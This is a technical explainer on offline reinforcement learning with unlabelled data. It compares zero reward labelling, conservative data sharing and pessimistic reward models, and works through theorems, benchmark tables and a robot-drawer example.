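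Theorem 4.3 corrects for this by including the quality of the data and the sampling error. In the example, the return of the data minus the reward bias is 0.96 for the recommended mixture and 0.84 for the reverse, so the ranking is now right. The best mixture $p^*$ minimises

$$\sum_{s,a}\left(C_1\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sqrt{p(s,a)}}+C_2\,d_L(s,a)\,\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{p(s,a)}\right)$$

The first term comes from sampling error and the second from reward bias. Both become large if the policy often takes a step that is rare in the mixture. The first term also applies to steps absent from the labelled data, so the new routes through the maze stay in the mixture.

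The constants depend on the amounts of data:

$$C_1=\frac{\gamma\,C_P}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{|\mathcal D^{\text{eff}}|}},\qquad C_2=\frac{|\mathcal D_L|}{(1-\gamma)\,|\mathcal D^{\text{eff}}|}$$

where $C_P$ reflects how hard the transition probabilities are to estimate. As unlabelled data accumulate, $C_2$ shrinks faster than $C_1$, and sampling error increasingly decides the best mixture. If only the first term mattered, $p^*$ would be proportional to $(d^\pi)^{2/3}$, which gives 81% A in the example. The second term alone gives back the 75% from Theorem 4.2.

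Yu and colleagues cannot apply this formula directly to the robot tasks because it requires $d^\pi$, and they describe estimating such distributions offline as an outstanding challenge. They use CDS as a substitute because it also reduces the distance between the policy and the data.

The theorem supports reweighting in general, but the evidence for the particular weights CDS uses is experimental. Those weights contain neither $d_L$ nor the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. They rely on the assumption that a policy tends to go where conservative values are high, and the researchers don't prove how close the resulting mixture comes to $p^*$.

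### Gains over plain zero labelling

The table gives success rates in per cent, except for hopper (*D4RL* scores) and the walker (returns). The last column shows results for CDS with true rewards on the shared data.

| Test | No sharing | Zero labelling | CDS+UDS | CDS, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, four tasks | 33.4 | 56.4 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Image tasks, ten tasks | 60.8 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
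| Hopper, expert and medium data | 77.1 | 64.4 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Hopper, expert and random data | 77.1 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Walker, three tasks | 926.6 | 796.7 | 1028.6 | 1013.6 |
| AntMaze, medium, single task | 17.2 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.5 |
| AntMaze, large, single task | 0.7 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 46.1 |
| AntMaze, medium, three goals | 21.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 36.7 |
| AntMaze, large, seven goals | 13.3 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

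The largest gains in success rate came in Meta-World and the large single-task maze, where plain zero labelling already beat no sharing. The weighting also undid most of the harm that zero labelling did elsewhere. On the walker, the jumping score rose from 1036.0 with zero labels to 1487.7 with CDS+UDS, close to the 1575.2 from the expert data alone. On the image tasks, plain zero labelling did worse than no sharing on all three placing tasks. CDS+UDS matched or beat no sharing on all ten tasks, though its lead on one was only 0.1 points.

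On hopper with medium data, CDS+UDS scored 78.3, which is 14 points higher than sharing the data without weighting. Discarding the medium data would have given 77.1, so most of the gain came from undoing the damage caused by sharing, and only 1.2 points were an improvement over not sharing at all.

In Meta-World, door closing accounts for about 10 of the 15 points of average gain. Its success rate rose from 12.3% to 54.0% (95% interval ±42.5 points), so the size of the average gain is very uncertain. The opening tasks improved less. Door opening rose from 51.9% to 61.3%, and drawer opening from 61.8% to 73.5%.

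Choosing which data to share seems to have mattered more than labelling them correctly. In Meta-World, sharing all the data with true rewards gave 59.4%, compared with 71.2% for sharing weighted data with false zero rewards. When the data were weighted, true rewards made no measurable difference in Meta-World, on the image tasks or on the walker, but they added 4 to 5 points in the mazes with several goals and about 4 points in hopper with medium data.

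CDS+UDS leads the reward predictor by 30 points in Meta-World, but part of that lead comes from CDS's weighting. Yu and colleagues never combined the predictor with CDS, though the weighting might have helped it too.

### Values trained on false zeros

One objection is that the method is circular, because CDS selects data by their Q-values, which the zero labels have already distorted in CDS+UDS. Suppose an old recording ends with the gripper opening the drawer by accident. The final step is labelled 0 and no step follows it, so its target value is 0. CDS then ranks one of the most useful steps in the data among the worst and reduces its weight.

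This error is partly harmless because the lower weight also weakens the false zero, which then does less to reduce the value of the labelled steps that open the drawer. Steps that lead towards states in the labelled data keep much of their value despite the zero. But the policy loses most of what it could have learned from the accidental success.

In the lopsided pool, A earns 1 and B earns 0.5. Each has 10 labelled copies, and A has another 190 unlabelled copies that are given zero reward. Without CQL's penalty, and with a hard threshold at the median of the labelled values, halfway between A and B, conservative data sharing never settles on which data to keep. The zero labels lower A's value to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the method drops A's unlabelled copies. A's value then returns to 1, the copies qualify again, and their zeros lower it back to 0.05.

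A soft weight does settle, but it doesn't rank A above B. If A's estimated value matched B's, A's unlabelled copies would have a weight of one half, and their false zeros would then keep A's value below 0.1. With the balanced batches used in the tests, the weighting raises A's value from 0.33 to 0.5, equal to B's, but no further, because the false zeros regain weight as A's value rises.

Circularity seems to have done little damage in most of the tests, since CDS performed about equally well with zero labels and with true rewards. CDS did worse with zero labels in the multi-goal mazes and in hopper with medium data. Circularity may be part of the reason, though false labels also hurt in other ways. Comparing the weights under both labellings would test this directly, but Yu and colleagues published average weights only for the earlier runs with true rewards.

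### Later ways to select data

This instability can arise even when the labels are correct. In *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that each Q-function update under CDS also changes the shared data, and therefore the behaviour policy. A strict threshold can stabilise training, but they warn that it may discard 90% of the shared data.

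Their alternative, UTDS, shares everything and penalises uncertainty instead. It trains several Q-networks from different random starting points and takes the standard deviation $\Gamma$ of their estimates. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. The training target becomes

$$r+\gamma\big(Q(s',a')-\beta_1\,\Gamma(s',a')\big)$$

If three networks value one action at 9, 10 and 11, and another at 4, 10 and 16, both actions have an average value of 10. With $\beta_1=1$, the penalty lowers the first average to about 9.2 and the second to about 5.1. A further penalty lowers the values of unrecorded actions. This penalty is strong early in training, when the estimates are still poor, and weakens as training continues.

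For linear problems, Bai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound depends on how well the pooled data cover the steps the best policy would take, so irrelevant extra data don't make it worse. They report that UTDS outperformed earlier sharing methods on a benchmark they built from three simulated domains.

Those results don't carry over to zero labels, because Bai and colleagues assume that the reward functions are known. An ensemble can't detect a false zero that all its networks have trained on, because their value estimates will be similar. The penalty therefore stays small, and the false label keeps its full influence. Bai and colleagues suggest learning the reward function when it is unknown, but this brings back the errors of a reward model.

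*Urban-Focused Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Data Sharing* (2024) considers the case where no reward function is available. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together, and selects stretches of recordings from other tasks that resemble the target task's data. This selection doesn't depend on Q-values, so false zeros can't distort it. But similar data aren't always the most useful. In *COG*, the task data contained no drawer-opening, and a similarity rule could have rejected the recordings that taught the robot to open the drawer.

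## With which data does zero labelling help, and with which does it fail?

Zero labelling helps most when the unlabelled data are plentiful and better than the labelled data. The false zeros do the most harm when neither dataset contains expert behaviour. Yu and colleagues tried seven pairings of labelled and unlabelled data on hopper, and in two of them zero labelling scored lower than training on the labelled data alone. The false labels caused one of these drops, and the added data caused the other, which correct labels would not have prevented.

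### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the labels

Zero labelling and oracle labelling train on the same transitions and differ only in the labels, so their scores and the no-sharing score together separate the two effects:

$$\text{zero}-\text{no sharing}=\underbrace{(\text{oracle}-\text{no sharing})}_{\text{effect of the data}}+\underbrace{(\text{zero}-\text{oracle})}_{\text{effect of the labels}}$$

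Each pairing has 10,000 labelled transitions and one million unlabelled ones, or 990,000 unlabelled ones when both sets come from an expert. The last two columns are differences between the published scores.

| Labelled and unlabelled data | No sharing | Oracle labelling | Zero labelling | Effect of the data | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and random | 77.1 | 86.1 | 78.8 | +9.0 | −7.3 |
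| Expert and medium | 77.1 | 64.6 | 64.8 | −12.5 | +0.2 |
| Expert and expert | 77.1 | 112.3 | 108.4 | +35.2 | −3.9 |
| Medium and random | 28.7 | 38.9 | 9.9 | +10.2 | −29.0 |
| Medium and expert | 28.7 | 107.5 | 106.7 | +78.8 | −0.8 |
| Random and medium | 9.6 | 69.8 | 47.1 | +60.2 | −22.7 |
| Random and expert | 9.6 | 102.8 | 95.9 | +93.2 | −6.9 |

When medium data were added to expert data, the medium data themselves lowered performance, as in the walker's jumping task. Better labels would not help, so the remedy is to discard the medium data or give them less weight.

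Zero labelling failed on the pairing of medium and random data for a different reason. True rewards raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, so the random data contained something useful. Zero rewards on the same data lowered the score to 9.9, about what a policy reaches when it trains on 10,000 random transitions alone.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The scores have no error ranges, and in an earlier run on expert and medium data, the range for zero labelling was ±11.7 points. Yu and colleagues also changed the CQL settings for random unlabelled data, leaving out the part of the penalty that pushes up the values of recorded actions and setting the penalty's strength to 1 instead of 5. The same no-sharing score of 77.1 is the baseline for all three expert pairings, so in at least one of them the baseline probably ran with different settings from the runs it is compared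 with. The column for the effect of the labels is safer to rely on, as long as the zero and oracle runs in each row shared their settings.

### Why expert data make the labels matter less

Zero labels lowered the score by 29 points in the medium-random pairing and by 23 points in the random-medium pairing. They lowered it by at most about 7 points in the other five pairings, all of which include expert data as either the labelled or the unlabelled set.

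A plausible explanation is that a policy depends less on accurate rewards when it has expert data. If the labelled data come from an expert, their true rewards are well above the zeros given to the unlabelled data, so the policy learns to prefer the expert's actions. If the unlabelled data come from an expert, a pessimistic policy can do well by staying close to them. If neither dataset comes from an expert, the policy has to improve on the behaviour in the data, which requires rewards that rank the steps correctly.

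The first and fourth rows of the table use the same random data with the same false zeros, but the zeros lower the score by 7 points when the labelled data is expert and by 29 when it is medium. Perhaps a half-trained hopper's steps are more like an untrained hopper's than an expert's steps are. The network would then average more of the false zeros into its values for the labelled steps. Nobody has tested this, and the whole pattern is based on seven dataset pairings for one simulated body.

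Weighting the shared data helped in both pairings where zero labelling had hurt performance. With medium and random data, CDS+UDS scored 33.2, which is above no sharing. With random and medium data, it scored 63.5, but the same weighting with true rewards reached 92.3, so the false labels lowered the score by about 29 points even with weighting.

### How much unlabelled data is enough

Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of unlabelled data. They kept 10,000 labelled transitions from an untrained policy and added between 10,000 and a million unlabelled transitions from an expert.

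| Unlabelled expert transitions | Zero labelling | CDS+UDS | Oracle labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 71.9 |
| 100,000 | 81.8 | 105.8 | 96.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 97.0 | 102.3 | 102.8 |

With 10,000 expert transitions, zero labelling gained almost nothing over the 9.6 for no sharing. The expert data were good enough, since the same transitions with true rewards raised the score to 71.9, and 10,000 expert transitions with true rewards and no other data scored 77.1 in the earlier test. Compared with true rewards, zero labels lowered the score by 62 points at this size, but by only 6 points with a million transitions.

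Yu and colleagues explain the drop by the trade-off in their theorem. A smaller dataset reduces sampling error less, and the reduction no longer outweighs the reward bias. The pool's make-up could also explain the drop, because experts supply half of the pool at the smallest size, 91% at the middle size and 99% at the largest, and a better pool gives the policy a better starting point. But if half of every batch came from the labelled data, as in the main hopper tests, training saw random and expert steps in equal parts at every size. The main change would then be in the variety of the expert steps, which supports the explanation from sampling error.

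In this test, zero labelling worked with ten times as much unlabelled as labelled data, but not with equal amounts. The test included no sizes in between, and it covered only the case where the unlabelled data are far better than the labelled data. CDS+UDS also failed on the smallest dataset. With so little data, the false zeros may have distorted the Q-values too badly for its weights to pick out the expert steps.

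### When the labelled data are already broad

Yu and colleagues varied the labelled data in another test, which measured success rates. Zero labelling clearly beat no sharing when the labelled data were a small expert set or came from a medium policy. With medium-replay data, the success rate of zero labelling fell to 0.0%, but CDS+UDS still beat no sharing. Yu and colleagues infer that sharing data without rewards is less useful when the labelled data already cover a wide range of behaviour.

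That inference would explain a small gain, but not a policy that never succeeds. Broad labelled data also can't be the whole cause of the failure, because zero labelling helped on other tasks in the same paper with medium-replay labelled data. In the main Meta-World test, it raised the success rate for door opening from 14.5% to 51.9%. On the walker's task of running forward, it raised the return from 590.1 to 665.0.

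### How wrong were the zeros?

With sparse rewards, the number of incorrect zero labels depends on how often the shared data contain accidental successes at the target task. Yu and colleagues measured that frequency with the true reward function. Two rows of their table are labelled "drawer open", but the first must be door opening, because its scores match those for door opening in a companion table.

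| Target task | Shared data that succeed | No sharing | Zero labelling | Oracle labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 47.4% | 14.5% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Close the door | 99.2% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 48.3% |
| Open the drawer | 0.1% | 16.0% | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| Close the drawer | 91.6% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

On average, about 24% of the shared data succeed at the two opening tasks. The average across all tasks is about 60%, which suggests that zero labelling did well despite mostly false labels, but most of that average comes from the two closing tasks, because the door and the drawer start closed in the other tasks' recordings.

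The four tasks therefore provide different kinds of evidence. Zero labelling gained the most on drawer opening, 46 points, where 99.9% of the shared data did not succeed and almost all the zeros were correct. Oracle labelling scored 7 points lower on that task with practically the same labels, so a 7-point difference can arise with hardly any difference in the labels. Drawer closing had no room for improvement. On door closing, nearly every label was false, and zero labelling gained only 8 points, compared with 44 for true rewards.

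Door opening is therefore the only one of the four tasks in which many of the zero labels were wrong and the policy still improved substantially. Zero labelling scored higher than oracle labelling on this task, but their 95% intervals (±25 and ±18 points) overlap.

Unlabelled data can also help without being given reward labels. Yu and colleagues compared their method with ACL, which uses the unlabelled data only to train the part of the network that turns states into features, then learns the tasks from the labelled data alone. ACL opened the drawer in 83.2% of attempts, more than zero labelling did. But it opened the door in only 2.8% and never closed the door, so it averaged 46.4% over the four tasks, compared with 56.4% for zero labelling. COMBO, which learns to simulate the environment from the data of all tasks, averaged 25.6%.

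In the mazes with several goals, less than 5% of the shared data was successful. If this figure counts recordings, the share of false labels is even smaller, because an ant earns its reward on a single step. Zero labelling scored 26.5% in the medium maze and 14.2% in the large one, about the same as oracle labelling (22.9% and 16.7%). Similar scores are expected when the labels are nearly identical, so these tests provide little evidence about how much harm false zeros do.

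### Why more wrong labels went with better policies

Yu and colleagues directly varied the number of wrong labels by filtering the shared Meta-World data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it succeeded at the target task, then labelling all of it zero.

| Target task | 5% succeed | 50% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.0% | 57.3% | 73.3% |
| Close the door | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
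| Open the drawer | 19.4% | 61.0% | 56.3% |
| Close the drawer | 66.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Average | 21.4% | 54.3% | 57.4% |

The policies improved as the labels got worse. With 5% successes, the average was 12 points lower than with no sharing, though the intervals overlap. The project page for an earlier version of the paper, *Abstract Form of Offline RL Objective Without Data Sharing*, presents this as evidence that zero labelling works when reward bias is high.

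However, the filter changed both the recordings and how many of their labels were false. When 90% of the shared data succeed, the policy sees many recordings of an arm opening the door, whereas at 5% most recordings show the door staying shut. The improvement comes from the better recordings, despite the extra false labels that come with them.

In the drawer task from the beginning, suppose an old recording takes 100 steps to open the drawer by accident, and the labelled recordings cover only the last 20 steps of such a route. The true reward on the final labelled step gives the state where the recordings meet a value of about $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$. Training passes this value back along the old recording, giving its first step a value of about 0.37. Only the last of the old recording's 100 labels is false, and the labelled data also supply the true reward for that step. A recording in which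 the arm never comes near the drawer has no false labels, but the policy learns little from it about opening drawers. Pessimism may add to the effect by keeping the policy close to whatever the recordings contain.

The reward bias at these high success rates is also smaller than it seems. If a policy opens the door more often than happens in the recordings, the bias term for the door-opening steps is negative, no matter how many of those steps have false labels.

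Door opening gives the cleanest comparison. Before filtering, 47.4% of its shared data was successful. Discarding just enough successes to lower that share to 5% would leave about 55% of the data, and discarding just enough failures to raise it to 90% would leave about 53%. If the filter worked this way, the two policies trained on nearly equal amounts of data. The policy trained on mostly successes reached a 73.3% success rate, while the one trained on mostly failures never opened the door.

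The same arithmetic gives a result that is hard to believe for drawer opening. Only 0.1% of the shared data for this task succeeded, so if 90% of the filtered data were successful, the filter would have kept about one transition in 900, or roughly 340 in all. So few transitions are unlikely to raise a policy from 16.0%, which it reaches without shared data, to 56.3%. Yu and colleagues do not report how much data each filter left, and the amounts may explain part of the results.

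The success rate for door closing stayed at 0.0% with every filter. Recordings in which the door is closed from the start count as successes but contain no example of closing it. The share of successes measures how many zero labels are wrong, but it can be a poor measure of how useful the recordings are.

### How well does the published guidance fit?

Yu and colleagues predict that zero labelling fails in one case, when the labelled data are narrow and mediocre and the unlabelled data are broad but no better. The hopper test with medium and random data confirms this.

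The favourable cases in their theory have mixed support. When both datasets came from an expert, zero labelling gained 31 points. When the unlabelled data were better than the labelled data, it gained between 37 and 86 points, but the gain disappeared with only 10,000 unlabelled transitions. When the labelled data were good and the unlabelled data poor, it gained 1.7 points from random data and lost 12.3 from medium data. In the single-task medium maze, however, combining expert labelled data with unlabelled recordings from the whole maze gave a gain of 65 points. When zero is close to the true reward, the labels do limited damage, but a gain also requires unlabelled data that contain something the expert data lack. None of these tests varies the length of the task, so they don't test the argument about long horizons.

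Several statements by Yu and colleagues don't match the numbers in their paper. They report that zero labelling beat no sharing in five of six hopper pairings, but they list seven pairings, and it won five of them. They call zero labelling competitive with oracle labelling in all four single-task tests, although in the large maze it reached 33.1% against oracle labelling's 50.2%. They also conclude from the filtering test that zero labelling doesn't help when the shared data are of low quality. Yet its largest gain in Meta-World was in drawer opening, where the shared data were of the lowest quality, judged by successes.

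The paper also gives practitioners a decision tree for choosing between plain zero labelling and CDS+UDS. On hopper, CDS+UDS scored higher than plain zero labelling in six of the seven dataset pairings and 2.3 points lower in the seventh, where both datasets came from an expert. It also scored 3.7 points lower in a test with 20,000 expert labels and medium unlabelled data. It beat no sharing in all seven pairings. These results make the weighting in CDS+UDS a sensible default, but whether to share the data at all matters more, since even CDS+UDS scored below no sharing on the walker's jumping task.

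### Auditing a sample

Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the labels requires true rewards for all the shared transitions. The owners of the robot arm don't have these, but they can score a random sample by hand.

Suppose they watch 200 old recordings, chosen at random, and the drawer opens in 6. The estimated success rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. So every zero is correct in at least 93% or so of the recordings. A successful recording has only one false label, on the step that opens the drawer. If each recording has 100 steps, about 0.03% of all labels are false.

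The sample should consist of whole recordings. If the owners scored 200 single steps instead, they would have only about a 6% chance of finding any rewarded steps, and might conclude that the drawer never opens.

They should also count the successes separately for each kind of recording, because the Meta-World rates ranged from 0.1% to 99.2% between tasks. If all 6 successes occur among the 20 sampled recordings of door closing, the rate for door closing is 30%, with an interval of about 15% to 52%, even though the overall rate is only 3%.

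A low success rate means that few labels are false, but the data still may not help. Zero labelling gained 46 points on drawer opening with 0.1% successes, changed little in the mazes with 2% to 4%, and did worse than no sharing in the filtered test with 5%. While watching the sample, the owners should look for recordings that reach a state from which the labelled recordings go on to succeed, such as one with the gripper on the drawer handle. Those recordings can extend the labelled routes even if the drawer never opens in them.

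If the success rate is high, the owners need to check whether the drawer was opened during the recordings or was already open at the start. If it was already open, the data resemble the door-closing case, in which the recordings contain the result but not the movement. If the recordings contain many real openings, the data resemble the door-opening case, and zero labelling has a good chance of working.

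With a dense reward, the owners can compare the average reward in a sample of the unlabelled data with the average in the labelled data. Zero labelling is more likely to help if the sample is clearly better and there are many more recordings like it. If the labelled data are excellent and the sample is mediocre, the false zeros probably do little harm, but pooling the two datasets may still lower the score, as it did with expert and medium hopper data. The owners have most reason to distrust zero labels when both the sample and the labelled data are mediocre.

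### Choosing between labels without live tests

Comparing estimated values is not a valid way to choose between a policy trained on zero labels and one trained on predicted rewards, because each value function estimates the return under its own labels.

Take a single policy that opens the drawer after 70 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ its true value at the start is $0.99^{70}\approx0.49$. If half the copies of the final step carry a false zero, zero labelling puts the value at about 0.25. A reward model that predicts the final reward correctly but adds 0.01 to each of the 70 earlier steps puts it at

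$$\sum_{t=0}^{69}0.99^{t}\times0.01+0.99^{70}\approx0.51+0.49=1.00$$

The policy is the same in all three cases. Choosing the highest estimate would favour the labels that inflate it most, and choosing the lowest would be just as arbitrary.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two ways to rank finished policies from recorded data. One compares the value functions learned during each policy's own training, which fails here. The other, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new value function for each finished policy and compares the estimates at the states where episodes start. If all the policies are evaluated with the same rewards, their estimates are at least on the same scale.

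The owners still have to decide which rewards to use for evaluation. The labelled data have true rewards but cover few situations. If a policy learned a new route from the old recordings, it will reach situations outside the labelled data, and the evaluation will have to extrapolate. The pooled data would cover the route, but the owners would again have to choose between zeros and predicted rewards to label it. Predicted rewards would credit a policy for actions whose rewards the predictor overestimates, while zeros would give no credit for a success that occurs only in the old recordings. The audited recordings help a little, since they have true rewards and come from the unlabelled data, but a few hundred of them will seldom cover everything a new policy does.

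Choosing policies offline is difficult even with correct rewards. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual evaluation methods often have their own settings to tune, which makes the problem circular. They propose a selection method without such settings and test it on Atari games. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that ranking policies by their estimated value, or by a cautious lower bound on it, can lead to a worse choice than other rankings, depending on the user's goal. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers on offline reinforcement learning avoid the problem by reporting results for the best settings. A user who can't test those settings may get lower scores than those published.

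A few live trials are very useful in this situation. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) considers a user who trains many policies offline but can test only some of them live. Picking those at random was competitive with more elaborate selection methods. With only one policy for each labelling, the owners can test both without preselecting, provided a failed attempt does no damage.

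The number of trials needed depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. If they differed as much as the Meta-World averages, 56% and 41%, the owners would need about 160 attempts with each policy for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In the single-task medium maze, the rates were 83% and 0%, so three attempts with the better policy would have produced at least one success more than 99% of the time.

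## Can a deliberately pessimistic reward model do better than either label?

In theory it can, and in most published tests it has. The method trains a reward model and then lowers each prediction by an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty, so the label stays close to the prediction when uncertainty is low and falls to zero when it is high. Hu and colleagues call their version provable data sharing (PDS), and it is the penalised reward model from their hopper and walker2d ablation. The size of the penalty is hard to set, and uncertainty is hard to measure because several models trained on the same labels can agree on a wrong reward.

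### One scale with both labels at its ends

PDS trains an ensemble, a group of reward models that all learn from the labelled data. Hu and colleagues use ten. For each unlabelled step, $\mu(s,a)$ is the mean of their predictions and $\sigma(s,a)$ is the standard deviation. The label is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\{\mu(s,a)-k\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\}$$

With $k=5$ and a mean prediction of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a label of 0.55. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the subtraction gives −0.2 and the label becomes 0.

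Increasing $k$ moves the label from learned-reward labelling towards zero labelling. At $k=0$, the label is the average prediction, which is learned-reward labelling. When $k$ is very large, even slight disagreement among the predictions reduces the label to 0, which is zero labelling.

The earlier example with a hundred mediocre actions shows why a point in between can be better. The labelled action earns 0.6, each mediocre action earns 0.2, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. We now add one unlabelled action that earns 0.9 and assume that the ensemble's $\sigma$ is 0.2 for every unlabelled action.

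| Penalty | Chance that some mediocre action outranks the labelled one | Chance that the 0.9 action outranks the labelled one |
|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ (plain prediction) | 90% | 93% |
| $k=1$ | 13% | 69% |
| $k=2$ | 0.3% | 31% |
| Zero labels | 0% | 0% |

A penalty of one standard deviation removes most of the risk while keeping most of the chance of finding the 0.9 action. The best $k$ depends on what the unlabelled data contain. If they contain no 0.9 action, zero labels are the safest choice.

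### Setting the penalty automatically

In the tests by Hu and colleagues, zero labels did well when the unlabelled data were poor, and plain prediction did well when they were good. Their automatic rule uses this pattern. It compares the mean reward of the labelled data, $\bar\mu_L$, with the mean predicted reward of the unlabelled data, $\bar\mu_U$:

$$k=25\cdot\frac{\max(\bar\mu_L-\bar\mu_U,\,0)}{|\bar\mu_L|+\epsilon}$$

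The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the means are 0.8 and 0.6, then $k=6.25$. If the unlabelled data look at least as good as the labelled data, $k=0$. The factor 25 was the same in every experiment, so the published scores don't depend on tuning it for each dataset.

The automatic version also subtracts $k\sigma$ from the lowest of the ten predictions instead of from their mean. If the predictions are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the label is somewhat pessimistic even at $k=0$.

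A weakness of the rule is that $\bar\mu_U$ comes from the reward model itself. Suppose the labelled data come from an expert and average 0.8, while the unlabelled data truly average 0.2. With the true means, $k$ would be 18.75. If the model instead estimates the unlabelled average at 0.72, $k$ is only 2.5, so the penalty shrinks as the overestimation grows. The owners of the robot arm could avoid this by taking $\bar\mu_U$ from their audited recordings.

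Hu and colleagues also varied $k$ by hand on hopper and walker2d, using labelled expert data with unlabelled random data and the reverse. They report that the results moved between those of zero labelling and plain prediction, and that an intermediate penalty gave the better trade-off. The automatic rule doesn't always give the best penalty. In the main experiments, zero labels scored 53.3 on hopper with expert and random data, and PDS scored 42.7. A larger penalty might have done better there, although the ranges overlap.

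### What the theorem guarantees

The theory again assumes a linear Markov decision process, here with $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$:

$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta,\qquad P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top m(s')$$

The parameters $\theta$ and $m$ are unknown. In this setting $\sigma$ comes from the formula given earlier, which uses the features of the labelled steps, and no ensemble is necessary. With high probability, every true reward lies within $\alpha\sigma$ of its prediction, where $\alpha$ is the width of the confidence interval. Subtracting $\alpha\sigma$ therefore gives a label with

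$$0\;\le\;r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\;\le\;2\alpha\,\sigma(s,a)$$

The left inequality means that the label never exceeds the true reward, which is also the main safety property of zero labels. The right inequality limits how far the label can fall below the true reward, and this limit shrinks as the amount of labelled data grows. A zero label falls short by the whole reward, however much labelled data there is.

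Theorem 4.3 of Hu and colleagues turns this into a bound on the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}\;+\;\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are logarithmic factors, and $c$ is a constant. The coverage coefficients $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each dataset covers the features that the best policy encounters. A dataset with ten times as many transitions but a tenth of the coverage has the same effect.

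The $N_1$ part comes from uncertainty about which state follows an action, and the other part comes from uncertainty about rewards. Suppose both datasets have equal coverage and there are 99 unlabelled transitions for every labelled one. Pooling the datasets cuts the $N_1$ part to a tenth of its size and leaves the reward part unchanged. Halving the reward part takes four times as many labels.

Without sharing, the reward part disappears, because every transition has its true reward, but the transition part is larger. Hu and colleagues give the ratio of the two bounds, with and without sharing, as roughly

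$$\sqrt{\frac{N_0C_0}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{c\sqrt d}$$

If the unlabelled data contribute three times as much coverage as the labelled data, the square root is 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c\ge1$, the remaining term is at most 0.02. The bound falls by about half, but proving that the policy itself improves would require a lower bound on the loss.

The theorem also requires $C_0$ to be positive. When each state-action pair has its own feature, this means the labelled data must already contain every step the best policy takes. A maze in which the unlabelled recordings supply a new route fails this condition. PDS may still work there, because the true reward for each step along the route is 0 and PDS lowers uncertain predictions to 0.

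The theorem covers a version of PDS that searches all plausible reward functions for the one with the lowest optimal value, then runs an algorithm that subtracts uncertainty from its Q-values. It doesn't apply to the experiments, which use an ensemble and IQL instead.

### Is the bias of zero labels really constant?

Hu and colleagues base their objection to the constant bias of zero labels on the average error of the labels over the pooled data:

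$$\mathbb{E}\,|r-\hat r_{\text{zero}}|=\frac{N_1}{N_0+N_1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_U}|r|$$

This error stays the same if both datasets grow in proportion, but rises if only the unlabelled data grow. The formula is correct, but it measures label error, not the reward bias in the theorem of Yu and colleagues.

The error from zero labels can also be tiny. In maze recordings with a single reward of 1 per 400 steps, it can't exceed 0.0025. In a dense-reward task where unlabelled steps have an average reward of 0.5 and make up 90% of the pool, it is 0.45. The error matters most when the zeros fall mainly on the better actions, as in the lopsided pool. PDS can reduce it only when there are enough labels for a reward model to identify those actions. With few labels, or with unlabelled data very unlike the labelled data, the PDS labels also fall to 0, as Hu and colleagues point out, and PDS then has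 the same bias as zero labels.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where the bias did hurt. In a simulated problem with the labelled data fixed at 32 observations, the policy trained with minimum-reward labels got worse as they added unlabelled data. Every method in that test used a learning algorithm that was not itself pessimistic, so nothing kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

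They also say they have proved that their method is better than zero labelling, but their argument doesn't show this. It relies on the fact that the error of minimum-reward labels can't fall below a constant. That error appears in an upper bound on the policy's loss, and a method with a higher bound can still have a smaller loss. Their formula also assigns the minimum reward to every step, whereas zero labelling keeps the true rewards on the labelled steps.

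### When the models share a mistake

The penalty protects the policy only if the models disagree where they are wrong, and an error they all share produces no disagreement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar penalty for models that predict the next state, where disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty due to limited data rather than randomness in the environment.

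Suppose the gripper in the labelled drawer recordings touches the handle only right before the drawer opens. All ten models may then learn to reward contact with the handle. In an old recording, the gripper rests on the handle of a closed drawer, and the models' predictions average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The true reward is 0, but the label is 0.85 with $k=5$ and still 0.65 with $k=25$. Removing the error would take $k=90$, which would also erase most of the correct labels.

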